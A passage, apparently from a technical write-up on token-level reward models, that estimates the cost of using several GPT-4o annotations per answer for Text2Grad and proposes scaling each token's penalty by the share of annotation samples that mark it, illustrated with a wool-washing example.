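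The main added work is generating the extra annotations. If the reward model adds 10% to training time with one annotation per answer, it could add around 80% with eight, although processing them together should reduce this. Using the method only when preparing the reward model's training data would take less compute. Eight GPT-4o annotations per answer would have raised Text2Grad's labelling cost from $73 to about $580, and the reward model would have learned from the most typical of the eight instead of a single sample.

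A developer could also keep all the samples and set each token's reward in proportion to the share of samples that mark it. In the wool example, "hard with boiling water" would get −1 because all four annotations mark it. "Scrub it" and the bleach advice would get −0.5, and the words that only A marks would get −0.25. Uncertain boundaries would have a smaller effect on the policy than parts that all the samples mark, but a fault that the reward model rarely marks would get only a weak penalty.
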